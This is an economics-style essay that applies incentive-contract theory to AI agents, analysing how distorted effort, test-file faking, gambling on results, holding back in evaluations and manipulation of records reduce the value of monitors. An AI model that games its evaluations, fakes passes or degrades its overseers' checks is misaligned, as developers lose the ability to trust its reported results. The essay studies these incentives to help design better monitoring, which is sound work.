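Suppose each unit of effort is worth 1 whether it goes into passing the tests or writing maintainable code, so f = (1, 1), and the tests respond only to the first, so g = (1, 0). The ideal surplus is 1. With r s² = 1, the developer gets 0.25. Removing all the noise from the tests raises this only to 0.5, because the angle between f and g is 45 degrees. If the developer also measures maintainability without noise and rewards it separately, it gets the full 1.

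Adding a new measure can therefore be worth more than making an existing one more precise. Let q₁ be r s² for the tests, and q₂ the same quantity for a new record of maintainability. Removing all the noise from the tests is worth q₁/(2(1 + q₁)), and adding the new record is worth 1/(2(1 + q₂)). The new record is worth more whenever q₁q₂ is below 1. If q₁ is 1, for example, the new record is worth more as long as it is less noisy than the tests are now.

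*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. A developer often has to accept more of one to reduce the other. For example, a maintainer's overall verdict may respond equally to both tasks, so that g = (1, 1), but be very noisy. Using the verdict gives a surplus of 2/(2 + r s²), which is higher than the 0.5 from noiseless tests as long as r s² is below 2.

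Unlike an employer, a developer training its own model doesn't have to compensate anyone for risk. It needs more training data when the measure is noisy, but more data doesn't reduce the angle between the measure and what the developer wants. The developer should therefore be more willing than an employer to accept a noisy but closely aligned measure.

A record can track the outcome closely in past data and still have a poor angle. For example, some repositories are easier to work in, which raises both test scores and code quality whatever the agent does. This makes scores and quality correlate across tasks, but it doesn't raise f·g, which includes only the effects of the agent's own effort. To validate a benchmark as a basis for reward, a developer has to find out whether work that raises the score also raises quality.

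Baker's 1992 model has only one task, but the agent knows more than the principal about each situation. Effort raises the outcome by v and the record by p, both of which vary from case to case, and the agent sees them before choosing how hard to work. It works hardest where p is high. The share of the ideal surplus that the principal gets is

E[vp]²/(E[v²] E[p²])

This share is the same squared cosine, calculated over situations instead of tasks. If v and p each have a mean and standard deviation of 1, the share is 25 percent when they are uncorrelated and 56 percent when their correlation is 0.5.

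### When tasks compete for effort

So far, work on one task has not made the other more costly. An agent with a limited budget of time or tokens usually has to take effort from one task to put it into another. To allow for this, let a₁ and a₂ be changes from what the agent would do without any incentive, and let their cost be

(a₁² + a₂²)/2 + c a₁a₂

where c is positive if the tasks compete and negative if work on one makes the other easier. If the developer has a noiseless record of the first task only, the best incentive strength is

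b = f₁ − c f₂

The second term is the harm from drawing effort away from the unrecorded task. With f = (1, 1), the developer gets (1 − c)/2 of the ideal surplus. That is half when c is 0, a quarter when c is 0.5 and three-quarters when c is −0.5, although f and g are the same in all three cases.

The accounting literature calls the fit between f and g congruity. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* shows that the usual index of congruity depends on the cost function, and suggests redefining the tasks so that the index applies again. In this example, the redefined tasks would be "more of both" and "more of one at the expense of the other". To judge a measure, a developer therefore needs to know both what it covers and where the agent will take the extra effort from.

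Competition between tasks can make even a perfect record useless as a basis for reward. Suppose maintainability is worth 2, passing the tests is worth 1, and c is 0.6. The formula gives b = −0.2, a penalty for passing. Since an agent can easily fail tests on purpose, the developer does better to set b to zero and ignore the tests when setting rewards. Holmström and Milgrom used this kind of reasoning to explain why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage even when part of the work is easy to measure.

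The tests regain their value if the developer also records maintainability. The surplus is 1.53 with a noiseless record of maintainability alone and 2.03 with both records. The tests therefore add 0.5 when combined with the maintainability record, although they add nothing by themselves. A developer that evaluates its monitors one at a time would miss this.

Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one agent with strong incentives and the others to a second agent with weak ones. This works only if the tasks can be separated. How to split time between tests and readability is a single decision that some agent has to make.

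### Coverage when agents have many tools

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They argue that distortion is inevitable, whatever the training method, and that it grows without limit as agents gain tools. Their argument starts from five axioms:

- Quality has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation reports on fewer dimensions than quality has.
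- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited budget of effort.
- An agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact.

The last axiom reflects that an agent can use two tools correctly and still combine them badly, for example by passing the wrong output from one to the other.

A further assumption, not among the axioms, describes what the agent maximises. Let w_i be the developer's value for dimension i, and m_i the weight the evaluation puts on it. The agent behaves as if its weight on dimension i were λm_i + (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluation covers that dimension, and (1 − λ)w_i if it doesn't. The alignment gap, λ, is between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent pursues the developer's aims, and at 1 it pursues only what the evaluation rewards.

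The distortion index D_i is the agent's weight divided by the developer's:

D_i = λm_i/w_i + (1 − λ) for covered dimensions

D_i = 1 − λ for the rest

Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into uncovered dimensions, which always have the lowest index. Suppose there are two equally valuable dimensions, the evaluation covers one of them at its true value, and λ is 0.5. The covered dimension has an index of 1, and the uncovered one has an index of 0.5. If quality in each dimension is the square root of effort, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the covered dimension instead of half, and total quality falls by 5 percent.

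The index is useful because developers can estimate it before deployment. Developers can often differentiate their reward model to find m_i, ask experts or users for w_i, and estimate λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. Wang and Huang give sycophancy as an example. If human raters can't easily tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasant error, a reward model trained on their ratings gives too much weight to user satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the agent flatters users.

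However, one of their rules for reading the index is wrong. They state that the agent overinvests in a covered dimension exactly when its index is above 1, but overinvestment depends on how the indices compare with one another. If the evaluation's weight on the covered dimension in the example above is lowered to 0.8, that dimension's index falls to 0.9, but the agent still gives it 76 percent of the effort because the other dimension's index is only 0.5.

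The result about tools follows from counting. If evaluating each dimension takes at least a fixed amount of resources, and the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions the developer can evaluate falls toward zero. Suppose half of all pairs of tools interact and the developer can run three checks per tool. Those checks cover 92 percent of the minimum number of dimensions for an agent with 10 tools, 12 percent for one with 100 tools and 1.2 percent for one with 1,000.

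Wang and Huang's inference from low coverage to severe distortion doesn't hold. It assumes that distortion always rises as coverage falls, which they take from their first result. But that result compares an evaluated agent with the ideal and doesn't compare levels of coverage. In their model, an agent that nobody evaluates has a weight of (1 − λ)w_i on every dimension. These are the developer's own weights scaled down, and effort carries no penalty up to the budget, so the agent does exactly what the developer wants. Distortion is therefore zero when there is no coverage, and greatest somewhere between no coverage and full coverage.

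The table gives the loss of quality for the square-root example with many equally valuable dimensions.

| Share of dimensions covered | λ = 0.5, with each covered dimension rewarded at its true value | λ = 0.5, with the same total reward on fewer dimensions | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 11% | 29% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 45% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% | 90% |

With a fixed λ below 1 and fixed reward weights, the loss almost disappears as coverage shrinks. The result Wang and Huang want requires that the agent optimise only for the evaluation, or that the reward become more concentrated as coverage falls. The second condition is plausible in training. The algorithm that Rad and colleagues analysed rescales the rewards in each group, so a grader that checks very little can change the model as much as one that checks a lot.

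A fixed λ is a strong assumption. Training on a narrow record could raise λ, and Wang and Huang expect developers to lower it by training models on corrections they previously enforced from outside. The linear model makes the opposite assumption about unmonitored agents, that they do no work without incentives. A trained model probably falls between the two, and where it falls determines whether thin coverage is worse than none.

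Wang and Huang also underrate evaluations that look at the final result as a whole. They argue that a single score, however sophisticated the grader, gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and so leaves almost everything uncontrolled. But in the linear model, a single score with g = (1, 1) recovers the entire surplus when f = (1, 1). The number of scores matters less than whether the score rises with each kind of work in proportion to its value. Such a score may be noisy or slow to arrive, as when a developer waits to see whether users keep a patch, but it doesn't need a separate check for every pair of tools. Even ordinary tests can cover many pairs at once, since a run that uses ten tools involves 45 pairs.

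The counting argument still gives a reason to expect trouble when developers add tools and keep the same piecemeal checks. Wang and Huang propose testing this directly by giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring its quality on dimensions the evaluation leaves out. They leave this experiment to future work.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that, above some level of capability, an agent starts to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. They reason that a weak agent gains most from real work, but the returns to real work diminish as its budget grows, until it gains more from degrading the evaluation. Beyond that point, a more capable agent could leave the developer worse off. The argument requires the returns to degrading the evaluation to diminish more slowly than the returns to real work, and they say they have not proved this in general.

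### Agents with preferences of their own

Wang and Huang's agent wants what the developer wants, apart from its response to the evaluation. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) asks whether a principal should prefer such an agent. In their model, a manager divides a firm's resources between two activities, such as profit and social impact. The manager knows how productive each activity is in the current situation and how much it will add to each measure, as in Baker's model. The manager also has a preferred division of resources and dislikes departing from it.

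If the firm measures profit well and impact badly, it wants strong incentives for profit, so that the manager uses what they know about it. But those incentives draw resources away from impact, and rewarding measured impact more strongly would mostly raise the measured score rather than impact itself. Chaigneau and colleagues show that the firm does best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than the firm does, and then to reward profit more strongly than it could with an unbiased manager. At the best combination, the manager's bias toward impact and the stronger reward for profit cancel out, and on average the manager divides resources exactly as the firm prefers.

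Suppose the correlation between measured and true profit is 0.9, the correlation between measured and true impact is only 0.1, and every other parameter is 1. The ideal manager would prefer to put a further 20 percent of the firm's resources into impact. Incentive pay adds 0.152 to the surplus with an unbiased manager and 0.165 with the ideal manager. It would add 0.405 if the firm measured impact as accurately as profit, so in this example better measurement helps much more than choosing the right manager.

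*Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026), an earlier paper with the same basic model, lists cases in which an unbiased agent is best. These include cases where the measures reveal output perfectly, where they are pure noise, and where the agent has no useful private information. An unbiased agent is also best if one measure reveals how the agent divided the resources, because the principal can then correct the division directly.

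A developer can try to train suitable preferences into a model, since it can't hire for them. For example, it could train a coding model to care about readability before rewarding it for passing tests. The theory assumes that the principal can observe the agent's preferences and that incentives don't change them. Neither assumption is safe for a model in training, because rewarding test results may weaken the preference that was supposed to offset the incentive to focus only on tests. Still, the theory provides a counterexample to the claim that an optimised agent must neglect whatever the evaluation measures badly.

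### An agent that can shape its results freely

In the models so far, the agent chooses its effort, and the result depends on that effort and on chance. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2024) studies a more flexible agent that can choose any probability distribution over results, though better distributions take more work.

Their simplest example has two results, success and failure. The agent chooses the probability of success, p, at a cost c(p). If it is risk-neutral and gets nothing for failure, it chooses the p at which the marginal cost c′(p) equals the bonus for success. When c(p) = p²/2, the principal pays a bonus of 0.8 to get a success rate of 0.8. This calculation doesn't depend on how strongly a success suggests that the agent worked.

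With many results, there is one such condition for each. Let w(x) be the pay for result x, u the agent's utility from pay, and c_μ(x) the marginal cost of making x slightly more likely when the current distribution is μ. The contract brings about μ only if

u(w(x)) = c_μ(x) + m

for every result x that the agent produces, where m is the same for all of them. If one result paid more than this, the agent would shift probability toward it from the others. The principal can still choose m, but the requirement that pay can't be negative determines the lowest m it can use. So it has no freedom left to adjust pay according to what each result reveals about effort.

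In a classical contract, pay depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely a result is when the agent works with how likely it is under one tempting alternative. A flexible agent can raise or lower the probability of any result relative to any other, so there is no fixed alternative to compare with. Pay must also rise with the result, because if a contract paid less for an excellent result than for a good one, as classical contracts sometimes do, a flexible agent would turn its excellent results into good ones, which also takes less effort.

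In *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates* (Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, 2021), the agent also controls the other records. It chooses the joint distribution of everything the principal values and everything the principal can observe. This changes the informativeness principle. A measure is now valuable if it helps the principal infer the outcome it cares about, and information about the agent's action has no value of its own. If the principal can base pay directly on the outcome, it gains nothing from other measures.

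Suppose a log shows which files a coding agent opened before it wrote a patch. Careful agents open more files, so Holmström's principle implies that the log is worth using even if the developer already knows whether the patch works. But an agent that can shape the log will simply open more files. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's principle implies that a developer who can reward working patches directly should ignore the log. Otherwise, the log is useful only as far as it still helps predict whether the patch works once the agent knows how the developer will use the log.

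Bonham and Riggs-Cragun divide the principal's problem into three steps. The principal first uses the available records to make an unbiased estimate of each thing it values. It then adds up the estimates, weighted by how much it values each thing, and finally bases pay on the total.

The second step contradicts an influential result by Rajiv Banker and Srikant Datar (1989), who found that each measure's weight should depend on how precise the measure is and how strongly it responds to the agent. Suppose a principal values two components equally, the agent's effort affects both equally, and the second component's record has four times the variance of the first's. Banker and Datar's rule gives the first component four times the weight. A flexible agent would then neglect the second, so Bonham and Riggs-Cragun give the two components equal weight. The multitask model leads to the same conclusion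 when noise doesn't matter, because the best record then has g proportional to f.

The estimates in the first step have to allow for the agent's efforts to look good. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun show that the best measurement rule discounts favourable evidence by just enough to make the final estimate unbiased. When an investment is only weakly related to later returns and reliable evidence about those returns is scarce, the rule records what the agent spent and does not estimate the benefit. The two researchers compare this with the accounting treatment of research spending.

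Xia's rankings of monitors apply to both flexible and classical agents. However, they assume that the agent can't influence each monitor's error rates, as it can in Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's work.

Real agents are less flexible than this. Georgiadis and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be unable to produce some distributions. A coding agent can't choose to fix a bug that it doesn't understand, however large the reward. The equation for pay needs only local flexibility, meaning that the agent can make small changes in any direction from what it is doing now. Where the agent lacks that, likelihood ratios become useful again. A developer can therefore make more use of indirect evidence, such as logs, where it has good reason to think that the agent can't shape that evidence.

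### Gambling on the record

An agent with much less freedom can still cause problems by taking risks. *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) studies an agent that works, sees roughly how the work is going, and can then add a gamble that leaves the average result unchanged. For example, a fund manager who is behind target can buy riskier assets. A coding agent that is behind can replace a partial fix with an ambitious rewrite that will either pass every test or break the program.

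Suppose an agent produces 6 units of output if it works, at a cost to itself of 1, and 4 units if it shirks. The principal observes output perfectly. If the agent can't gamble, the principal can pay it 1 for an output of at least 6 and nothing otherwise, and the agent receives no rent. Now suppose that after shirking, the agent can gamble its 4 units for a two-thirds chance of 6 and a one-third chance of 0. With a bonus of w, working gives the agent w − 1 and shirking gives it 2w/3 on average, so it works only if w is at least 3.

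The possibility of gambling triples the cost of getting the agent to work, even though the record is always accurate and the agent never actually gambles. A monitor that showed output before any gamble would be worth 2 per task, but it may be hard to build because a successful gamble can leave the same final record as careful work.

Agents gamble wherever the contract makes their utility convex, so that a gain raises their utility more than an equal loss lowers it. By mixing high and low results, an agent can get the average utility of any two points on its pay schedule. It therefore behaves as if it faced the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the schedule. Barron and colleagues prove that the principal does at least as well by offering that curve, which removes any reason to gamble. In the example, the principal could pay 0.5 per unit up to 6 units. A worker would still get 3, but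 a shirker would gain nothing from gambling.

This rules out contracts that pay little for ordinary results and a lot for exceptional ones, such as the option-like contract that Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb studied. If the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, the best contract that deters gambling is linear. For a risk-averse agent, it may be linear over some results and flatten out at higher ones.

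The assumption that gambling leaves average output unchanged favors the principal, because an agent may also accept gambles that lower it. In the example with a bonus of 3 for reaching 6 units, an agent with 4 units would accept a gamble with equal chances of 6 and 0 if it had no better gamble. Average output would fall from 4 to 3, while the agent's average pay would rise from 0 to 1.5. A developer that rewards a coding agent only for reaching a high pass mark gives it the same kind of reason to abandon a sound partial fix.

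Risk can benefit the developer. If a developer runs an agent ten times and keeps only the best patch, it gains from variation between the runs, provided that failed attempts do no damage and it can recognise the best patch. The incentive to take risks becomes harmful when the developer has to accept every result, or when the test used to choose the best patch misses serious faults.

How much the threat of gambling restricts the contract depends on the agent's control over risk. When gambling is itself a burden to the agent, Barron and colleagues find that the best contract can reward high results more than proportionately, though not by enough to make a gamble worthwhile. As that burden shrinks, the best contract approaches a linear one. *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (Palomino and Prat, 2002) studies a fund manager who controls the riskiness of a portfolio but can't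 choose just any gamble. Under general conditions, the best contract in this model is a fixed bonus for returns above a threshold, which an agent free to choose any gamble would exploit.

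## When the agent can alter the record

An agent that distorts its work to raise its score still does real work, but an agent that manipulates its record raises its score without changing the outcome at all. How manipulation affects the value of a better monitor depends on how hard it is for the agent to manipulate the record.

### Faking a pass

In the earlier bonus example, where working costs the agent 1, the old monitor passes honest work with probability 0.8 and shirking with probability 0.4. For the new monitor, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2. Switching to the new monitor lowers expected pay from 2.0 to 1.29, a saving of 0.71.

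Now suppose that the agent can fake the new monitor's record but not the old one's. The old monitor might be a reviewer who runs the program by hand, and the new one an automated test suite whose files the agent can edit. By spending g on faking, a shirking agent raises its chance of passing the new monitor from 0.2 to 0.7. It prefers to work only if

0.9w − 1 ≥ 0.7w − g

so the bonus w must be at least (1 − g)/0.2. It must also be at least 1.43, as before, to deter shirking without faking.

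When faking costs the agent g = 0.3, the bonus is 3.5 and expected pay is 3.15, so a principal forced to switch to the new monitor loses 1.15 per task. If faking is free, expected pay is 4.5 and the loss is 2.5. Each 0.1 increase in g lowers expected pay by 0.45. The two monitors are equally good for the principal at g = 0.56, and the principal gets the full gain of 0.71 once g reaches 0.71, because faking is then no better for the agent than ordinary shirking.

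The agent doesn't fake anything in any of these cases, because the principal pays it enough to make work more attractive. A search of the logs for manipulation would find nothing, and the loss would appear only in the wage bill. The loss is smaller if the principal would rather give up on getting work. If work is worth 3 more to the principal than shirking, the principal nets 1.0 under the old monitor. Under the new one, getting work would require paying 3.15, so the principal gives up and nets nothing.

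A developer training its own model can set a reward of 3.5 as easily as one of 1.43, so this kind of faking does it little harm. Its main concern is whether faking passes as often as honest work. If faking raised the pass rate to 0.95, the agent would work only if g ≥ 1 + 0.05w, and a larger reward makes that condition harder to meet. With g = 1.2, the reward has to lie between 1.43 and 4, and with g = 0.3, no reward makes the agent work.

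Unverified self-reports are the extreme case. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* points out that if nobody checks an agent's claim of success, any bonus for the claim makes claiming success the agent's best choice, whatever happened. Faking success then takes no effort and always works, so the record carries no information about whether the agent succeeded.

### Ranking monitors after the agent has responded

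If shirkers never fake, the new monitor ranks above the old one in the Blackwell order. If they fake, the new monitor's pass rates become 0.9 and 0.7, and the ranking reverses, because turning half of the old monitor's failures into passes produces those same rates. A developer that measures error rates on agents with no reason to fake can therefore rank two monitors in the wrong order.

The principal has to rank monitors by the records they produce after the agent has responded, and also account for the burden of that response on the agent. When g is between 0.56 and 0.71, the new monitor is the better choice even though a faked record would be less informative than the old monitor's, because the burden of faking discourages shirking. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that hold back in AI evaluations. In its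 model, relying more on the scores to decide on future deployment makes the public record more informative for any given behaviour, but also makes the agent hold back more.

The loss of 1.15 arises only because the new monitor replaces the old one. Suppose instead that the principal runs both monitors, their errors are independent, and it pays the bonus only if the agent passes both. An agent that works then gets the bonus with probability 0.72, and one that fakes gets it with probability 0.28. At g = 0.3, the bonus is 1.59 and expected pay is 1.15, which is 0.85 less than with the old monitor alone. Even if faking takes no effort, expected pay is 1.64, which is still 0.36 less.

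So it can be worth adding a record the agent can fake alongside one it can't, even when relying on the fakeable record alone would be a mistake. The informativeness principle still works if the principal applies it to the pass rates after faking. The calculation assumes that faking the new record doesn't also help the agent pass the old monitor, so a developer whose two monitors read the same editable file wouldn't get this benefit.

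More intensive testing can also be what makes manipulation worthwhile. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study a principal that has an agent on probation and wants to hire it only if it is of the good type. A good agent always makes a high effort, and a bad one can imitate it at a cost of c per unit of time. High effort produces a pass at rate p, which leads to hiring, and low effort produces a failure at rate q, which leads to firing. Let H be the value to the agent of being hired, F the value of being fired, and V a bad agent's value of remaining on probation. A bad agent refrains from imitation only if

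p(H − V) + q(V − F) ≤ c

The left side is what a bad agent would gain by imitating a good one, through a better chance of passing and a lower chance of failing. If the principal tests more intensively than the condition allows, the bad agent behaves like a good one and the principal can't tell them apart. Cetemen and Dilmé therefore describe the condition as an information budget. Suppose that c is 2, that being hired is worth 10 more than staying on probation, and that being fired is worth 5 less. The principal can then look for passes at a rate of 0.2 or for failures at a rate of 0.4, but not both at those rates. If the stakes double, the principal can test only half as intensively.

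### Manipulation by degrees

An agent can often choose how much to manipulate, for example by special-casing one test input or fifty. In the linear model, let the record be a + m plus noise with variance s², where a is effort and m is manipulation. Effort costs the agent a²/2 as before, and manipulation costs it m²/(2k), so a higher gameability k lowers the cost of any given amount of manipulation.

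With incentive strength b, another unit of manipulation earns the agent b and costs it m/k at the margin. It therefore chooses a = b and m = kb. The cost of this manipulation is kb²/2, so the surplus is

b − b²/2 − k b²/2 − r b² s²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = 1/(1 + k + r s²)

and the surplus at that incentive strength is

1/(2(1 + k + r s²))

In this model, the principal knows that the agent will add kb to the record, and it lowers the fixed part of the pay by enough to offset this. It still loses, because it has to compensate the agent for the cost of manipulating and because, to keep that cost down, it weakens the incentives.

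Manipulation works here like a second task in the multitask model. It adds to the record but is worth nothing to the principal. Without noise, the principal gets a share 1/(1 + k) of the ideal surplus, where k is the gameability. This share corresponds to the squared cosine of the angle between the measure and the value in the multitask model, so a gameability of 1 halves the surplus, as an angle of 45 degrees does.

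The table shows what the principal gains by removing all the noise from a record when r s² starts at 1.

| Gameability k | Surplus with r s² = 1 | Surplus with no noise | Value of removing the noise | Manipulation before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.33 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.6 and 0.75 |

The same improvement in precision is worth ten times as much when the agent can't manipulate the record as when k is 3. In the last column, manipulation increases when the noise goes away, because the principal responds by raising b. A developer that sees more manipulation after an upgrade therefore can't conclude that the upgrade was a mistake.

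Less noise and lower gameability are complements, meaning each is worth more when combined with the other. Starting from k = 3 and r s² = 1, removing the noise alone adds 0.025 and removing the gameability alone adds 0.15, but doing both adds 0.4. A developer that evaluates the two improvements separately could reject both, even when making them together would be well worth the cost.

The surplus depends on noise and gameability only through their sum, but more data reduces only the noise. Suppose an agent settles on one way of working and the principal bases the agent's pay on the average of n independent records of that work. The noise term falls to r s²/n, but the gameability term, k, stays the same. With k = 1 and r s² = 1, the surplus rises from 0.167 with one record to 0.238 with ten, and it can never exceed 0.25. With k = 0, it would approach 0.5 as n grows.

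This difference matters more to a developer than to an employer because a developer can often run thousands of test episodes. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 and the agent inflates each score by 0.5, averaging 100 scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 but leaves the inflation at 0.5. A developer that knows k can subtract the inflation, but k may differ between models. At the same incentive strength, a model with k = 3 records four times as much as a model with k = 0 that does the same work. Picking the model with the highest average score would then select for skill at manipulation, and a larger sample would make that choice more certain.

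### When manipulation does damage

Manipulation often harms the principal directly as well as through the agent's pay, the only harm considered so far. Goldman and Slezak (2006), in *An equilibrium model of incentive contracts in the presence of information manipulation*, study managers paid in stock who divert valuable resources to misrepresent their firm's performance. A coding agent that special-cases the test inputs leaves behind code that someone has to find and remove.

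Let each unit of manipulation destroy h units of value. The best incentive strength becomes

b = (1 − hk)/(1 + k + r s²)

and the surplus becomes (1 − hk)²/(2(1 + k + r s²)). Göx and Michaeli (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion, Incentive Contracting, and Performance Manipulation*, derive the equivalent formulas for a risk-neutral agent. With k = 1 and no noise, the surplus is 0.25 if manipulation is harmless and 0.0625 if each unit destroys half a unit of value. If each unit destroys a full unit, the principal does best to offer no incentives, and a more precise record is worth nothing.

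The quantity hk matters even more when a developer trains its own model and doesn't have to compensate it for effort or manipulation. Raising b by one unit adds one unit of work and k units of manipulation, for a net benefit of 1 − hk. The developer therefore wants incentives as strong as its training method allows if hk is below 1, and no incentives if hk is above 1. Noise doesn't affect that choice, but it does affect how much data training needs.

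### Why the best contract may leave some manipulation in place

In the linear model, the principal can prevent all manipulation only by setting b to zero. The marginal cost of manipulation, m/k, is zero when m is zero, so any reward for a higher record makes some manipulation worthwhile. But with b at zero, the agent does no work either. With k = 1 and no noise, the principal does better to set b at 0.5 and accept that half of the recorded performance is fake.

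*The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation* (Crocker and Slemrod, 2007) studies managers who privately observe their firm's earnings and can spend resources to inflate the report. It concludes that pay based on reported earnings can't make a manager both maximise profits and report them honestly, so an efficient contract has to tolerate some manipulation.

Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic (2014), in *Optimal Contracts with Performance Manipulation*, consider a manager who also knows their own productivity better than the firm does. The firm again does best by tying pay less closely to reported earnings than it would if the manager couldn't manipulate them. Making manipulation harder, for example through better corporate governance, increases output and the firm's value and reduces expected manipulation. The best contract in their model is convex, so pay rises faster at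 higher reported earnings. Such a contract would be risky with agents who can gamble, like those Barron and colleagues studied.

A principal may also have reason to tolerate some falsification when the agent has private information. *Costly Distortion of Information in Agency Problems* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 1995) models an agent who knows something relevant that the principal doesn't and can misstate it at a cost. The principal can write a contract that removes every reason to misstate it, but this may give the agent too large an information rent, which is what the agent earns from knowing more than the principal. Allowing some falsification wastes resources but can reduce this rent by more than the amount wasted.

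Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, found that tolerating falsification can also be optimal when the contract's purpose is to share risk. In their model, a risk-averse party has an uncertain income and can falsify how much it received. Under the best contract that prevents falsification, the payment is constant over low incomes and then rises by less than one unit for each extra unit of income. This limits how much risk the two parties can share, so the best contract overall may involve falsification, though never at the highest incomes. Lacker and Weinberg also give conditions under which the best contract involves none.

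Whether the principal gains by tolerating manipulation depends on how the cost of manipulation grows with its amount. Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, proves that if every unit of manipulation costs the same, the best contract gives the agent no reason to manipulate. If the agent sometimes manipulates under a contract, the principal can instead pay it, for an honest record of each result, what it would have had left after the cost of manipulation. The agent then has the same incentive to work but no longer spends anything on manipulation.

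A constant cost per unit of manipulation also limits how strong incentives can be. If that cost is 0.3 in the linear model, the agent manipulates as much as it can whenever b exceeds 0.3, so the principal sets b no higher than 0.3. The surplus is then 0.21 with r s² = 1 and 0.255 with no noise, so a perfectly precise record adds 0.045, compared with 0.25 when manipulation is impossible. The possibility of manipulation therefore removes more than four-fifths of the value of precision, even though the agent never manipulates.

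The principal can gain by tolerating small lies if large ones reduce the agent's utility disproportionately more. Suppose a task is to fix two bugs. Working reduces the agent's utility by 1, and an agent that works fixes both bugs with probability 0.8, one with probability 0.1 and neither with probability 0.1. An agent that shirks fixes both with probability 0.4, one with probability 0.1 and neither with probability 0.5. Faking one fix reduces the agent's utility by 1, but faking two reduces it by 4, perhaps because the second fake makes the first easier to detect.

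A contract that prevents all faking can pay at most 1 more for each extra fix. Working then raises the agent's expected pay by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than its cost of 1, so the agent shirks. The principal can instead pay 2.5 for two recorded fixes and nothing for fewer. An agent that has fixed one bug then fakes the other, but an agent that has fixed neither doesn't find it worthwhile to fake both. Working now raises expected pay by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, which just covers its cost. The principal pays 2.25 on average and accepts a false record on one task in ten.

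If faking two fixes cost only 2, the same contract would fail. An agent that had fixed neither bug would fake both and keep 0.5, and the gain from working would fall back to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Tolerance works in this example only because faking two fixes costs too much to be worthwhile for an agent that has fixed neither bug.

Lauzier proves that convex costs of this kind can make a contract that allows manipulation optimal when higher results are always stronger evidence of effort. The paper's three-result illustration is less convincing. In it, effort only turns middling results into good ones, and an agent with a middling result can fake a good one under the tolerant contract. A risk-neutral agent therefore gains from a genuinely good result only the cost of faking it, which is also the most it could gain under a manipulation-proof contract. The tolerant contract creates waste without strengthening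 the incentive. Tolerating manipulation is worthwhile only if effort also prevents results so bad that they would be too costly for the agent to cover up.

The principal can also adjust its standards for expected manipulation. Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta studied a test whose inputs an applicant can falsify at a cost. As *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) summarises their result, the best test sets the pass mark above the level that qualifies an applicant, so even a qualified applicant has to falsify a little to pass. An honest applicant who is just good enough therefore fails. A developer that raises its pass mark to offset expected gaming will likewise fail a model that is just good enough and doesn't game the test.

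Making manipulation harder usually reduces it. In the linear model it always does, because b never rises enough to outweigh the fall in k. *Performance Pay, Internal Control, and Employee Misconduct* finds exceptions in a model where employees can falsely claim to have reached a target. A profit-maximising firm in that model uses internal controls mainly to improve its pay contract, and in some situations the controls make manipulation worse.

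### Manipulation that makes a record more informative

In most of these models, the principal would be better off if manipulation were impossible. But manipulation can help the principal by making the record more informative. If an agent that has done good work can manipulate the record more easily than one that hasn't, or has more to gain by it, then manipulation is evidence of good work.

In an early example, Demski's *Performance Measure Manipulation* (1998) describes a manager who works for two periods and reports the output of the first before the total becomes public at the end. The manager can shift output between the periods without detection, but only after learning early how the second period is going. If only hard-working managers learn this in time, similar results in both periods suggest hard work, and the principal can gain by encouraging managers to smooth their results. If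 every manager learns it in time, the ability to shift output generally harms the principal.

Demski's result depends on limits to what the manager can communicate. *Lying to Speak the Truth* (Povel and Strobl, 2023) obtains a similar result without such limits. In its model, a manager's effort makes a good final outcome more likely. A preliminary report is a noisy signal of that outcome, and the manager can turn a bad report into a good one at a cost. The principal can base pay on both the report and the outcome, and can choose how costly manipulation is.

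In the bonus example, suppose the final outcome is good with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if it shirks, and the preliminary report matches the outcome three times in four. If nobody manipulates the report, it adds no information about effort beyond the outcome, so by the informativeness principle the principal should ignore it. Paying 2.5 for a good outcome costs 2.0 on average if the agent works.

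Now suppose the principal pays a bonus of 2.29 only if both the report and the outcome are good, and sets the cost of manipulation at 0.42. After a bad report, an agent that worked still has a 57 percent chance of a good outcome, but one that shirked has only an 18 percent chance. Changing the report is therefore worth 1.31 to the agent that worked and 0.42 to the one that shirked. Only the agent that worked would gain more than the manipulation costs, so only it has a reason to change the report.

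The working agent still collects the bonus with probability 0.8, but a shirker's chance drops from 0.4 to 0.3, because a shirker doesn't correct a report that is wrongly bad. A working agent is therefore 2.67 times as likely as a shirker to collect the bonus, up from twice as likely. Expected pay falls to 1.83, even though the principal has to compensate the agent for manipulating 35 percent of its reports. The report is worth 0.17 to the principal with selective manipulation and nothing without it.

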